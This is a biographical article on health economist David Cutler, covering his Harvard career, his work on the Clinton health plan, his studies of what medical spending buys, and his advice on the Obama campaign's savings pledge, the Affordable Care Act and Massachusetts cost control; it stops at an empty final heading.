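# David Cutler: Health Economist, Policy Adviser and Student of AI in Medicine

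## Training, Harvard posts and the Clinton White House

David M. Cutler (born 1965) is an American health economist. He is the Otto Eckstein Professor of Applied Economics at Harvard University and has led its social science division since the end of 2024. Most of his research concerns what Americans get for the money they spend on medical care, and how much of that spending they could cut without making anyone sicker. He worked on health reform in the Clinton White House, was senior health care adviser to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign, and has written three books. His Harvard faculty page, *David M. Cutler*, also lists a 2024 chapter on how artificial intelligence could affect health spending.

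### Education and academic posts

Cutler has spent nearly his whole career at Harvard. He earned his bachelor's degree in economics there in 1987 and his doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 1991, where his main adviser was James Poterba, a specialist in public finance. Harvard hired him as an assistant professor the same year. According to Harvard University's *Biography*, he became John L. Loeb Associate Professor of Social Sciences in 1995, received tenure in 1997, and from 2014 to 2019 held the title of Harvard College Professor, which recognizes undergraduate teaching. He was appointed to the Eckstein chair in 2005, according to his curriculum vitae (Cutler, 2013). He also holds secondary appointments at Harvard's schools of government and public health.

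He has been dean twice. From 2003 to 2008 he headed the social science division of the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. The biography gives his title as associate dean of the faculty for social sciences, while *Dean of Social Science Spring Leave* (Hoekstra, 2024) gives it as "dean of the Division of Social Science". Hopi Hoekstra is dean of the whole faculty.

Cutler's current deanship began as a temporary appointment. Robinson (2024) reported in the *Harvard Crimson*, the student newspaper, that he would stand in from the end of December 2024 while the sociologist Lawrence Bobo took a semester's leave. Bobo then stepped down, and *Harvard Social Science Dean Lawrence Bobo Steps Down* (Mao and Paulus, 2025) reports that Cutler agreed to stay as interim dean for two more academic years, with the search for a permanent dean to start in the fall of 2026. The Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences'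 *David M. Cutler* page lists him as Dean of Social Science, without "interim". In his first semester, as the Trump administration attacked Harvard's funding, he asked the division's faculty to plan for a 20 percent budget shortfall and announced the removal of the faculty leaders of the Center for Middle Eastern Studies.

In the Miller Center's *David Cutler Oral History*, an interview for an archive on the Clinton presidency, Cutler recalled that he came to health care without ever having taken a course in it. Larry Summers, the Harvard economist he had worked for as an undergraduate, told him that many governments were interested in health care and that maybe he should learn about it. Another Harvard economist, Martin Feldstein, gave him a little money to travel around the country and ask the established health economists what mattered. There were few of them, because a cohort had entered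 the field around the time the big public insurance programs began in the 1960s, and almost nobody had followed for ten or fifteen years. Very basic questions were still open, including what happened to patients when the government changed how it paid hospitals.

### How Americans pay for health care

Most working-age Americans get health insurance through an employer, which chooses the available plans and pays most of the premium. Economists generally think workers ultimately bear this cost, because a firm that spends more on premiums spends less on wages. Medicare, a federal program, covers people aged 65 and over and many people with disabilities. Medicaid, which the federal government and the states fund together, covers people on low incomes. In the early 1990s, tens of millions of people had no insurance.

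Insurers have traditionally paid doctors and hospitals separately for each visit, test or operation, an arrangement called fee-for-service. Doctors and hospitals therefore earn more by providing more services, and patients, who pay only a small part of the bill, have little reason to object.

By 1993 health care took up about a seventh of the American economy, and official projections put it at 18 percent or more by 2000. The federal government pays for Medicare and much of Medicaid, so rising costs meant higher taxes, bigger deficits or less spending on everything else. Cutler often heard President Clinton complain that the government would soon do nothing but write health care checks. Canada covered everybody and spent about 40 percent less. Researchers had also found that some parts of the United States spent perhaps twice as much as others with no visible difference in health. Cutler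 told the Miller Center that he never saw much sense in worrying about health care's share of national income. A country can reasonably spend a lot on something that is worth it, so the important question is how much of the spending does any good. His dissertation took up a small, answerable piece of that question.

### Paying hospitals less

Until 1983 Medicare paid hospitals roughly what they reported spending on care. Congress then replaced this with prospective payment, under which Medicare pays a fixed amount for each admission based on the patient's diagnosis. A hospital that spends less than the fixed amount keeps the difference, and one that spends more takes the loss. This raised the worry that hospitals would skimp on care or send patients home too early.

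Cutler published his answer in 1995 in *Econometrica*, as *The Incidence of Adverse Medical Outcomes Under Prospective Payment*. His design relied on two changes that the reform made at once. It ended the extra payments hospitals had received for additional treatment, and it changed the average price of treating a given kind of patient, raising it for some hospitals and lowering it for others. Cutler could therefore examine whether patients fared worse where the price had fallen and, separately, what happened when hospitals were no longer paid for extra services.

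Where prices fell, a larger share of deaths occurred in the hospital or shortly after discharge, but mortality a year after discharge was no higher. The lower payments seem to have hastened some deaths among patients who would have died within the year anyway. Readmissions also rose. Cutler tied the rise to the loss of payment for additional services, but attributed it to changes in hospital accounting rather than to patients being sicker.

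One-year survival held up after Medicare changed the incentives of nearly every hospital in the country, which was encouraging for a government trying to spend less. But this doesn't show that the cuts did no harm. A one-year death rate can miss the months lost by a patient who dies in March instead of October, and it doesn't measure pain or disability. Cutler later concluded that prospective payment lowered spending somewhat and "didn't do enormously bad things".

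### A year in the White House

Cutler worked on general economics for Clinton's 1992 campaign and hardly touched health care. On New Year's Day 1993, he got a call from Laura Tyson, who was about to chair the Council of Economic Advisers, the president's in-house group of economists. She wanted to share an economist for health care with Robert Rubin, who was to run the new National Economic Council, which coordinates economic policy across the government. Cutler moved to Washington around inauguration day. He left the job at the end of January 1994 but stayed on as a consultant for some months. His curriculum vitae lists the second half of this shared job as "Director, National Economic Council", which can mislead. Rubin ran the council, and Cutler, who was in his late twenties, held a staff-level post.

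He took the job believing it would hurt his career. Harvard gave him a year's leave but, as far as he remembered, no extra time to earn tenure.

Within about a week he was working almost entirely on health reform. Hillary Clinton led the effort, and Ira Magaziner, a management consultant with no background in health care, ran it from day to day. Cutler saw Magaziner for several hours a day and Hillary Clinton about once a week. Much of his work was explaining health care to Rubin, Tyson and other senior officials who knew little about it. He also wrote memos for them and kept track of the council economists on the various working groups. He talked to skeptical business groups, and to reporters when Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan questioned the cost estimates.

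Cutler took charge of studying wage and price controls for medicine, partly because he considered them a disaster and wanted to be in a position to contain the idea. He volunteered for the talks with drug companies about prices for a similar reason. The head of the agency that ran Medicare told Clinton the agency could impose Medicare's prices on all payers within 90 days, but Clinton did not take up the offer.

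The economists quarreled with the political staff over jobs. The White House hoped the economists would say that reform would create many jobs, but they refused because they expected savings on premiums to raise wages and have little effect on hiring. Cutler thought "your real income will go up" was a good selling point, but it was not the one the White House wanted.

### What the Clinton plan proposed

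The president's two main goals were universal coverage and control of costs. Under his 1,342-page bill, employers would pay for a standard and rather generous package of benefits, with subsidies to help them afford it. People in small and medium-sized firms would buy insurance through regional "health alliances", where private insurers would have to accept everyone and charge everyone the same price. Savings in Medicare and Medicaid and a higher cigarette tax would help pay for the plan.

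The central idea was managed competition, a design in which insurers compete for members under common rules and members pay the extra cost of more expensive plans. If a plan wastes money, its premium rises and people leave it. The economists in the administration much preferred this to a single government insurer. But there was little evidence on how much it would save, and the Congressional Budget Office, whose estimates effectively serve as a bill's official cost, was unlikely to credit savings without such evidence.

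So the plan added a legal limit on how fast premiums could grow. By Cutler's account, the government's actuaries, who estimated costs for the administration, kept rejecting drafts of the limit as leaky until Magaziner told them to write it themselves in a form they would have to count as saving money. They did so without believing that the limit would hold in practice, because by custom they had to estimate the bill as written.

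Cutler thought the result was a "house of cards". He reasoned that the plan had to cover everyone and help reduce the deficit without a broad tax increase, so it depended on very large private-sector savings that nobody knew how to produce reliably. Even if the limit on premiums held, there was no guarantee that doctors and hospitals would cut waste rather than useful care. If the limit failed, the country would have generous benefits for all and no restraint on costs, and the federal government would pay, directly or indirectly, about 60 to 65 cents of each additional dollar.

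He tried to raise this through his superiors at the time and heard back that the people in charge did not want to discuss it. He does not claim any part of the plan as his own. As far as he could tell, nobody at the working level felt it was their product.

### Why it failed

Congress never passed the plan. Republican opposition hardened, in part because both parties thought that whoever delivered national health insurance would get political credit for a generation, as the Democrats had for Social Security under Franklin Roosevelt. Small insurers, which made their money by selecting healthy customers and would probably have gone out of business under the plan, paid for a well-known series of television advertisements against it. The Congressional Budget Office decided to count the compulsory premiums as a tax. In February 1994 the Business Roundtable, which represents large companies, endorsed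 a rival bill. The economy was also recovering, and people worried less about losing their insurance.

Cutler gives some weight to all this and to the way the administration drew up the plan, which he called "about as bad a process as has ever been invented for anything". In the spring of 1993, about 500 people in working groups wrote option papers that, he said, never came off the shelves. They felt that nobody cared what they thought, and the public got the impression of a secret committee.

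He puts most of the blame on the substance, however. He argues that the administration assumed people wanted lower spending, when they wanted value for money. It should have targeted waste, in his view, and then been willing to pay openly for care worth having.

This account is one participant's memory, about ten years later, and Cutler admitted his bias as an economist who felt that his side had not been heard. He advised going slower and showing people that each piece worked before adding the next, but there was a serious argument against this at the time. In 1988 Congress had expanded Medicare and charged the elderly for it before they saw much benefit, and the outcry forced a repeal the following year. The White House's political staff concluded that no plan could put the savings first and the coverage later, which is more or less what the economists were proposing. Cutler conceded the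 logic of this, and also that he would probably have ignored his own advice if a veteran of the Johnson years had given it to him in 1993.

Employers then moved their workers into managed care plans, which limit the choice of doctor and bargain hard over prices. In 2000 health care still took only about 13.5 percent of national income, less than nearly everyone had forecast. But Cutler noted that this was not managed competition, since many workers had no real choice of plan, so the idea at the center of the Clinton plan remained largely untested.

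### Harvard tries managed competition

Harvard, Cutler's own university, had long subsidized its more generous health plans more heavily than its cheaper ones. In 1995 it began to move to an equal contribution for every plan, leaving employees to pay any difference in full. Cutler and Sarah Reber used the change as a test and studied its consequences in *Paying for Health Insurance*, which the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published in 1998.

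Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one plan costs $6,000 a year and another $4,000, and the employer pays 80 percent of either. The employee pays $1,200 or $800, so the better plan costs only $400 more. If the employer instead contributes $3,200 whichever plan the employee picks, the employee pays $2,800 or $800, a difference of $2,000. Many employees will then reconsider the cheaper plan, even though neither plan has changed.

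Cutler and Reber estimated that a Harvard health plan lost about 2 percent of its members in the short run for each 1 percent rise in its price. Insurers had to respond, and Harvard's premiums fell by nearly 10 percent relative to premiums elsewhere in the Boston area. So far, these results match what the theory of managed competition predicts.

The people who left the most generous plan were younger and healthier than those who stayed, so the average cost of covering its members rose. Its premium went up, which drove out the healthiest of the remaining members and pushed the premium up again. This was a result of adverse selection, the tendency of sicker people to choose more generous insurance. It made the long-run response to the new prices three times the short-run response, and within three years the most generous plan was gone.

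The insurer charged only what its members cost, but that price drove out some employees who valued the better plan. A fairly healthy employee would have paid the extra cost of her own coverage, but she left because the price also included the cost of sicker members. Once the plan closed, even people willing to pay the inflated price could not buy it. Cutler and Reber estimated the loss at 2 to 4 percent of baseline health spending.

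Competition probably left Harvard and its staff, taken together, better off, since the fall of nearly 10 percent in premiums outweighed that loss. It is less clear whether society gained, because some of the lower premium may have come out of insurers' profits, and moving money from an insurer to a university doesn't save doctors' time or hospital beds. The evidence also comes from a single employer with a well-paid and well-informed workforce.

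For managed competition in general, the study supports two claims that the Clinton economists had to accept largely on trust: that people will switch plans over price, and that premiums will fall when they do. It also exposes a weakness that the usual rules for insurers do not fix. Requiring every insurer to accept all applicants at one price stops insurers from avoiding sick people, but healthy people can still choose the cheaper plans. The standard remedy is risk adjustment, in which the employer or the government pays a plan more for members who are likely to be expensive, so that a generous plan does not have to charge extra just because it attracts sick people. This requires a good prediction of what each person will cost, and an insurer that can predict better than the payment formula still has a reason to seek out healthy people.

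## What medical spending buys: research and books, 1998-2021

After leaving Washington, Cutler kept thinking about ways to ration medical care. Then, over lunch, the economist Zvi Griliches challenged him to explain why he thought Griliches was getting too much care. Roger Lowenstein tells the story in *The Quality Cure?* (2005), a *New York Times Magazine* article. Cutler concluded that he had been studying the costs of medicine and ignoring the benefits. From then on he argued that even large increases in medical spending can be worthwhile if the health they buy is worth more than the money.

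Hardly anyone had tried to measure what medical spending buys. Doing so takes three numbers: how much more a country spends on medicine, how much longer people live as a result, and what a year of life is worth. The first is fairly easy to find, and most disputes about Cutler's work concern the other two.

### The price of treating a heart attack

Cutler's best-known attempt is *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998), which he wrote with Joseph Newhouse, Dahlia Remler and Mark McClellan, an economist and physician who later ran Medicare. They wanted to measure a quality-adjusted price, meaning the price of a treatment after allowing for improvement in the health it produces. They chose heart attacks because these are common and expensive, and because the main outcome, survival, is easy to measure. Almost 40 percent of elderly patients died within a year of an attack.

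The government's medical price index was rising much faster than general inflation. At the time, government statisticians priced a fixed set of items, such as a day in a hospital room, at the hospital's list price. In the working-paper version, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (1996) applied this method to the detailed bills of one large teaching hospital, then corrected it step by step.

They began with list prices, which many insurers no longer paid, and substituted the hospital's own costs. They then updated the list of services every year. Between 1983 and 1994 the price of a hospital room rose 60 percent, but the average stay after a heart attack fell 36 percent, so an index that goes on pricing the old, long stay exaggerates the increase. Next they priced whole treatments, such as a bypass operation, as Medicare does. Only in the last step did they count survival. The measured growth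 in prices shrank and finally turned negative:

| How the price is measured | Yearly change beyond general inflation |
|---|---|
| Official index for all medical care | +3.4% |
| Official method, heart attacks at one hospital | +3.3% |
| Hospital's costs instead of list prices | +2.4% |
| Services updated every year | +0.7% |
| Whole treatments | about +0.5% |
| Longer survival counted | −1.1% |

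For the last step they used Medicare records on about 230,000 elderly heart attack patients a year. Average life expectancy after a heart attack rose by 8 months, from 5 years and 2 months in 1984 to 5 years and 10 months in 1991. Over the same period, hospital spending in the year after the attack rose by $3,600 per patient, adjusted for inflation.

They valued an extra year of life at $25,000 beyond the ordinary cost of supporting a person for that year. With future years discounted, the 8 months were worth somewhat under $15,000. Subtracting the extra spending left a net gain of about $11,000. They compared this gain with the roughly $110,000 an elderly patient would consume in total over about five remaining years of life. On that basis, the index fell about 9 percent in seven years.

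This price is the income a patient would need to be as well off as a patient in 1984. It fell even though the bill for treating a heart attack went up. Cutler had opposed price controls while working in the White House, and he now had another argument against them. If spending was rising mainly because patients were getting more and better treatment, freezing prices would not address the cause.

The result depends on how much of the longer survival came from treatment. Heart attack patients might also have lived longer because they smoked less or ate better. As a check, the four economists subtracted the trend among elderly people in general, who gained 4 months of life over the period while their medical costs rose by about $400. This reduced the net gain to about $5,000.

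The estimate also depends on the value of a year of life. In a follow-up, *Pricing Heart Attack Treatments*, Cutler, McClellan and colleagues (2001) extended the data to 1994. Patients in 1994 lived a full year longer than those in 1984, at an extra cost of $6,682, and the index fell by 1.5 percent a year. If a year of life is worth $10,000, the fall is only 0.2 percent a year, and if it is worth $100,000, the fall is 13.7 percent. It is fairly safe to say that patients got more than their money's worth, but the size of the gain is very uncertain.

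In the follow-up, most of the growth in spending came from a change in the kind of treatment, as the share of elderly patients who had at least one major cardiac procedure rose from about a tenth to nearly half. But according to the clinical evidence the team used, drugs accounted for most of the fall in early deaths, above all aspirin, beta blockers and clot-dissolving drugs. Angioplasty, in which a doctor opens a blocked artery with a small balloon, accounted for about a tenth, and bypass surgery for almost none. These figures may understate the value of surgery, which improves with practice and can also relieve symptoms. Still, they suggest that heart attack care as a whole can be well worth its cost even though its cheapest treatments produce much of the benefit.

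### *Your Money or Your Life*

Cutler made the argument for general readers in *Your Money or Your Life* (2004), with newborns, depression and heart disease as its main examples. He valued a year of life at $100,000, four times the cautious figure used in the heart attack studies.

Economists estimate the value of a year of life from what people pay to reduce small risks. Jeff Madrick explains the method with air bags in *Quality Care* (2004), his review of the book for Harvard Magazine. An air bag costs about $300 and saves one life for every 10,000 installed, so 10,000 buyers spend $3 million to save one person. If that person would live another 30 years, they are paying $100,000 for each year. Researchers have made similar calculations for fire alarms and for the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. Cutler put the range at $75,000 to $150,000 per year of life.

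By this standard, his cases look very good. Doctors spent about $70,000 more on each low-birth-weight infant than in 1950, and many more survived. Cutler valued the gain at $350,000 per infant, after subtracting for disability and its costs to society. He estimated that the longer life from heart treatment was worth four times what the treatment cost. According to Lowenstein, a 45-year-old could expect to use $30,000 of cardiac care over a lifetime and to live three years longer because of improved technology.

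Cutler went further and argued that the gains for newborns and heart patients alone were large enough to justify the growth of all medical spending, even if the rest of it achieved nothing. But we can learn very little from this argument about how much waste there is, because the growth could be justified even if most of the new spending were wasted.

Madrick was uneasy about the valuation too, because people are not always rational about remote risks and differ in how much they value life, especially at different ages. He still thought the calculations suggested, at least, that the spending was worthwhile.

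The second half of Cutler's argument was about how to pay for care. Fee-for-service payment rewarded extra treatment, and managed care plans had mostly tried to limit it. Cutler wanted what people now call value-based payment, which pays providers according to patients' results or the total cost of their care instead of the number of services. His 2004 version put most weight on results. For the uninsured, he proposed tax credits for buying insurance, worth $6,000 to a poor family and less to families with higher incomes. He thought the whole scheme might cost the government another $100 billion a year.

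In one of the early trials, HealthPartners, a nonprofit health plan in Minneapolis, paid doctors a bonus if their diabetic patients controlled their blood sugar and cholesterol, didn't smoke and took aspirin daily. The share of patients who met every target rose from 5 percent in 1996 to 17 percent in 2003. Diabetes care may have been improving anyway, so the bonuses may not account for the whole increase.

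Cutler and his colleagues estimated that HealthPartners' diabetes program cost $330 a patient and would save roughly $30,000 over each patient's life. But HealthPartners saved only slightly more than it spent. Most of the benefit went to patients and their employers, and members who changed jobs often moved to another insurer, which then benefited from their better health. This is why Cutler wanted Medicare to lead. It is big enough to change how doctors work, and it covers nearly everyone in old age, when the complications of diabetes become expensive.

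### What reviewers made of it

CommonWealth's interview article *Economist David Cutler says increased life expectancy comes at a price* summarized Cutler's cure for rising health costs as "Get used to it." Lowenstein's long, sympathetic profile brought Cutler's ideas to a much wider audience. Washington Monthly's *Pay for performance medicine* (2005) called the profile "penetrating", while The Health Care Blog's *POLICY* complained that many of the concepts weren't that new.

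The most damaging criticism was that other countries get the same health for less money. Canada spent about 10 percent of its national income on health care, compared with 15 percent in the United States, and Canadians were just as healthy by the usual measures. Madrick cited research that traced the extra spending to high prices and the weak bargaining power of America's many separate insurers. He found it inexplicable that Cutler did not address this directly, since it is a strong argument for a single government insurer.

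Cutler's side replied, in part, that new technology was pushing up costs everywhere, however a country paid its doctors. Since 1960, health spending had grown by 5.1 percent a year in the United States and by an average of 4.9 percent in six of the G7 countries. New technology explains why American spending grew, but not why it was so much higher to begin with. Americans could be getting good value from each new treatment and still be paying too much for all of them.

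Madrick also doubted that anyone could measure quality well enough to pay for it, and wanted proper definitions and payment formulas instead of a few hopeful examples. Larry Summers, Cutler's old mentor, was skeptical as well. I think this is the book's weakest point.

### Forty years of spending and survival

Newborns and heart patients are cases where medicine has done unusually well. *The Value of Medical Spending in the United States, 1960–2000*, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2006, examined spending across the whole medical system. Cutler wrote it with Allison Rosen and Sandeep Vijan, physicians at the University of Michigan.

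A baby born in 2000 could expect to live 6.97 years longer than one born in 1960. Expected lifetime medical spending had risen by about $69,000, in 2002 dollars. The three researchers credited medical care with half of the added life, about three and a half years, so each of those years cost $19,900.

Cutler and his co-authors assumed that medicine accounted for half of the gain in life expectancy. They based this on earlier research, which had credited medicine with at least half of the decline in deaths in infancy and at least half of the decline in deaths from cardiovascular disease. Together, these declines produced about 90 percent of the gain. They also checked two causes largely outside medicine. Less smoking and fewer deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide together explained 21 percent of the gain, well below the 50 percent they had allowed for all nonmedical causes. This makes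 the assumption plausible, but the check leaves out many other influences on how long people live.

For newborns, the share of the gain in life expectancy that came from medicine hardly matters. Even if medicine produced only a quarter of the gain, each added year of life cost just $39,800. The share matters a lot for people aged 65, whose cost per year gained was $84,700 if medicine produced half the gain and $169,400 if it produced a quarter. Nobody knows the true share, so it is unclear whether spending on this group met the $100,000 standard.

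At age 65, the cost of an added year of life rose from $46,800 in the 1970s to $121,000 in the 1980s and $145,000 in the 1990s. Physicians for a National Health Program (PNHP), which campaigns for a single government insurer, headlined its comment *$145,000 for an additional year of life*. Cutler and his co-authors conceded that the 1990s figure fails many tests of value. They suggested that doctors had adopted the cheap and effective treatments first, such as drugs for high blood pressure, and that much of the care of older people aims to provide comfort rather than prolong life.

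That second explanation suggests the calculation is biased against medicine, because it gives no credit for better quality of life. But the researchers also discounted future spending by 3 percent a year and not the future years of life they divided it by, which makes medicine look better. Treating both alike would raise the cost per year of life gained, particularly for newborns, many of whose added years come in old age.

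### The average and the margin

All these studies measure averages. A country can get good value from its medical spending as a whole and still waste the last third of it. Cutler and his co-authors made a similar point in 1996, noting that extra care for heart attacks often brings benefits at a relatively high cost.

In a debate that Cato Unbound introduced in *About this Issue*, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, proposed cutting American medical spending in half. His best evidence was an experiment that the RAND Corporation ran from 1974 to 1982. The researchers randomly assigned more than two thousand families to insurance plans that ranged from free care to almost no coverage. Families with free care used about 30 percent more medical care, but on average their general health was no better.

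Cutler agreed with much of this. Researchers at Dartmouth had estimated that Medicare could save 25 to 30 percent if the high-spending parts of the country behaved like the low-spending ones. Cutler added 10 percent for needless spending on billing, claims, scheduling and other paperwork. That came to 35 percent of the national medical bill, and he thought better information and fewer errors might bring the total close to Hanson's half.

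But he denied that Americans had been better off with the medicine of 1975. He posed a choice between today's care at today's prices and $5,000 a year with only the care available in 1975. He had met no more than a handful of people who would take the money. He argued that new treatments bring large benefits over time, but that at any given moment doctors also use them on many patients who gain little.

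The quiz is a good answer to anyone who thinks medical progress has been worthless, but a weaker one to Hanson, because the only choices are all of the progress since 1975 or none of it. Hanson wanted to know what would happen if Americans kept modern medicine but used much less of it.

They disagreed mainly over how to cut spending. Hanson thought almost any method would do, including higher prices for patients. Cutler replied that patients who have to pay more cut back indiscriminately, and that some stop taking drugs for high blood pressure. He preferred to change what doctors and hospitals do, through better information and payment methods. Hanson answered that if crude cuts remove helpful and harmful care in equal measure, they still save a lot of money without making health worse overall. He asked what, specifically, was wrong with the studies that supported this view.

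Cutler never gave a direct answer, but he thought it possible, though unlikely, that random cuts in high-spending areas would do no harm. Dana Goldman, a RAND economist in the same debate, replied more concretely that the experiment was three decades old and that many effective drugs had arrived since. The experiment also included nobody over 65. Hanson's evidence gives good reason to believe that a lot of care does little, but it only weakly supports halving the medical care of people who are already seriously ill.

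### *The Quality Cure* and the turn to waste

In 2004, Cutler argued that higher medical spending had been good for Americans. He told Lowenstein that about 20 percent of spending was unnecessary, but he treated waste as a secondary problem that was very hard to fix. In the debate with Hanson, the figure was 35 percent or more. After the health reform debate of 2009 and 2010, Cutler wrote a paper on why health care had been so slow to reorganize. He blamed public insurance programs that pay for the volume of care instead of its value, and a lack of good information about quality.

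His second book, *The Quality Cure* (2014), builds on that diagnosis. Its title is Lowenstein's headline without the question mark, and according to its subtitle, attention to quality "Can Save Your Life and Lower Spending Too". By then Cutler had helped design the Affordable Care Act, as Harold Pollack notes in *Curbside Consult #17*, an interview about the book.

The remedies are better information, different payment and better organization, and each needs the others. Lowenstein had found that most clinics could not say how many heart patients they had, let alone how many had their blood pressure under control. Without those numbers, a clinic can't manage its patients' health, and an insurer can't reward it for doing so. But a clinic paid per visit has little reason to buy the computers or hire the staff needed to collect them. Even with the right data and incentives, somebody has to make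 sure that patients get routine care every time.

Tallahassee Memorial Hospital in Florida is an example of how better organization can reduce deaths. Its staff gave heart attack patients aspirin and beta blockers, but not consistently. When they began to do so systematically, and got emergency doctors and cardiologists to talk to each other sooner, the death rate after heart attacks fell from 12 to 6 percent in two years.

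That is an impressive gain in quality, but the case for savings was weaker. General Electric, which paid doctors bonuses for good diabetes care, reported that the average cost of a properly treated patient fell by $350 a year. HealthPartners recovered only part of its investment through fewer hospital stays. Critics also pointed out that such bonuses reward doctors for doing something, when cutting waste often means doing nothing, and that doctors may game the measures. If a third of care is useless, most of the savings have to come from doing fewer operations, scans and specialist visits, which would reduce the income of the people who provide them.

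The two books are consistent, since spending can be worthwhile on average and wasteful at the margin, but they suit different political purposes. A government can cite the first to argue that it can afford to let spending grow, or the second to promise that it can spend less without making anyone sicker, though that promise is much harder to keep. In later work, Cutler looked to AI for some of the same savings.

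### Obesity and cities

Cutler has also worked on health outside the clinic, often with the Harvard economist Edward Glaeser. In *Why Have Americans Become More Obese?* (2003), they and Jesse Shapiro argued that Americans had gained weight mainly because they ate more, and that they ate more because food had become much quicker to prepare. Vacuum packing, better preservatives, deep freezing and microwave ovens let factories do the cooking that families used to do at home. Cheaper and faster food normally makes people better off, but it may not help those who struggle to control how much they eat. Cutler and Glaeser's book *Survival of the City* (2021) is about how cities can adapt to pandemics and other threats.

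## Advising Obama and Massachusetts, and what happened to health spending

Cutler kept advising Democratic politicians after he left Washington. According to Harvard University, he worked for the presidential campaigns of Bill Bradley in 2000 and John Kerry in 2004, then became senior health care adviser to Barack Obama's 2008 campaign. He had watched the Clinton plan fail after it relied on savings that nobody knew how to produce. He estimated the savings for Obama himself, and critics were still quoting his estimate years later.

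### The $2,500 promise

Obama wanted to keep employer insurance and add options for people without coverage at work. *Barack Obama's Plan for a Healthy America*, from Obama for America, proposed letting them buy a new public plan or an approved private one through a national exchange, with subsidies for those who needed them. Insurers would have to accept every applicant and could not charge sick people more. Employers who contributed little to their workers' coverage would pay a percentage of payroll. Parents would have to insure their children, but adults could still go without coverage. The campaign expected the government to spend $50 billion to $65 billion a year on the plan, and promised a typical family savings of up to $2,500 a year.

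The $2,500 came from a memo of May 29, 2007, which Cutler wrote with two Harvard colleagues, the physician David Blumenthal and the economist Jeffrey Liebman. All three were unpaid advisers. They estimated that a set of reforms would save between $200 billion and $214 billion a year, according to KFF Health News' *New York Times Examines Potential for Cost Savings in Obama's Health Plan*. Of this, $77 billion would come from electronic medical records, a figure from a RAND study. The campaign also expected savings from better prevention and care of chronic illness, lower overhead at insurers, less unpaid hospital care, and a government fund to pay part of the most expensive patients' bills. That fund would lower premiums mainly by moving the cost to taxpayers.

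Cutler explained the next step in an email to the fact-checkers Henig and Robertson, who reported it in *Obama's Inflated Health 'Savings'* (2008). The advisers divided the total savings by the population and multiplied by four. With about 300 million Americans, $200 billion comes to roughly $670 a person, or $2,700 for a family of four. But the campaign's range for total savings started at $120 billion, which gives $1,600 a family by the same method.

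Much of the money would go first to employers, insurers and the government, but Cutler argued that it could reach families later as higher wages, lower taxes or lower premiums. Economists usually take this view of who pays for health insurance, but Obama gave voters a simpler promise in June 2008, that he would "lower premiums by up to $2,500" by the end of his first term. The plan promised savings on "medical expenditures", while his campaign, Obama for America, promised them on premiums in its *Background Questions and Answers on Health Care Plan*. Cutler said the campaign was trying to "find a way to talk to people in a way they understand".

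The date was even harder to defend. RAND had projected savings of $77 billion a year only once 90 percent of doctors and hospitals were using electronic records well, which it did not expect until 2019. Until then it projected an average of $42 billion a year, and the country was already saving part of that without Obama. In 2006 only about one doctor in eight had electronic records. The Congressional Budget Office objected that RAND had estimated potential savings instead of likely ones, and had set aside studies in which the records did no good or caused harm. Cutler replied that the campaign's estimate was still conservative because it left out other savings. He thought the full amount could be reached within two presidential terms, but Obama was promising it sooner.

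Other experts were harsher. John Sheils of the Lewin Group, a health care consulting firm, called the savings "just dramatically overstated" in the Los Angeles Times article *Obama takes on healthcare*. His firm later estimated the savings at $426 per family, according to *The Obama Health Care Plan*, a critique from the conservative Heritage Foundation. In FactCheck.org's *Dubious Health Savings Claim*, the MIT economist Jonathan Gruber said he knew of "zero credible evidence" for the promise. Jason Furman, the campaign's economic policy director, maintained that the estimates were conservative and that much of the savings would come quickly.

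PolitiFact rated the claim "Half True". Holan (2008), in *Savings projection is best case scenario*, compared it with an independent analysis by Kenneth Thorpe of Emory University and estimated savings of $1,500 to $2,000 per family. Her figure was lower because she divided by 140 million tax filers, many of them single people, while Cutler had counted families of four. Thorpe's total, $203 billion to $273 billion a year by 2012, was at least as large as the one in Cutler's memo, but Cutler and his colleagues had warned that there was "no consensus in the research community" about what each element would save. The campaign's main mistake was to present a speculative saving for the whole economy as a cut in premiums by a set date.

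*Investor's Business Daily* later calculated that premiums had risen by $4,865 since the promise. In a report quoted in ACA Signups' *In which Investor's Business Daily exaggerates something they didn't need to exaggerate*, Cutler answered that the promised $2,500 applied to all health costs, not just premiums.

### Forecasting the Affordable Care Act

In the debate over Obama's reform, Cutler mainly argued that it would slow health spending. He and Judy Feder of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, designed a "failsafe" that would automatically cut Medicare payments and other subsidies if the promised savings did not appear. He also joined Henry Aaron of the Brookings Institution and other economists in a letter urging Congress to pass the bill as a basis for controlling costs. Aaron and Cutler conceded in the letter that nobody had proved preventive care could slow the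 growth of medical spending, though Obama's campaign had counted on prevention for part of the $2,500 in savings it promised a typical family.

In January 2010, Cutler said of health care reform, "This is a path, not a leap" (Walsh, 2010, *Doubts about health care reform*). He expected it to take a decade. In March he forecast savings of nearly $600 billion over ten years in a *Wall Street Journal* article, which Physicians for a National Health Program reprinted in *David Cutler on ten ideas to bend the cost curve*. By June the bill had become law, and Reichard (2010) reported that Cutler considered it reasonable to aim for spending growth 1.5 percentage points a year slower, as information technology gradually made care more efficient. He forecast that this would save the federal government $580 billion in 2010–2019 and $3.5 trillion in the decade after that.

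Official forecasters expected much smaller savings. Medicare's Office of the Actuary (OACT) had found that the cost-control provisions in an early House version of the bill would have "a relatively small savings impact". It projected that national health spending would be 2.7 percent higher in 2019 than without the bill, because more people would have insurance. Such forecasters give little credit to measures without a track record, a problem the Clinton economists had also faced in 1993. Cutler was betting that many untested changes would work together.

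In May 2010, less than two months after Obama signed the Affordable Care Act, Cutler sent a memo to Larry Summers, who ran the National Economic Council. He warned that the officials in charge lacked the skills and organization to put the law into effect. The federal insurance website broke down when it opened in October 2013.

### A spending target for Massachusetts

Cutler was also a key adviser on the cost-control law that Massachusetts passed in 2012, and he is a former member of the Health Policy Commission that the law created. He advises many companies and groups on health care, according to Harvard University.

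Massachusetts set a yearly target for the growth of all public and private health spending, tied to the expected long-run growth of the state's economy. The target was 3.6 percent for the first five years. The commission can require a hospital group or insurer whose costs grow too fast to file an improvement plan, but it cannot set prices.

Spending grew by less than the target in 2013, the first year. In 2023 it grew by 8.6 percent, against a target of 3.6 percent. It is hard to judge the law from either result, because health spending grew slowly nationwide in 2013 and quickly in 2023.

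### A trillion dollars below the forecast

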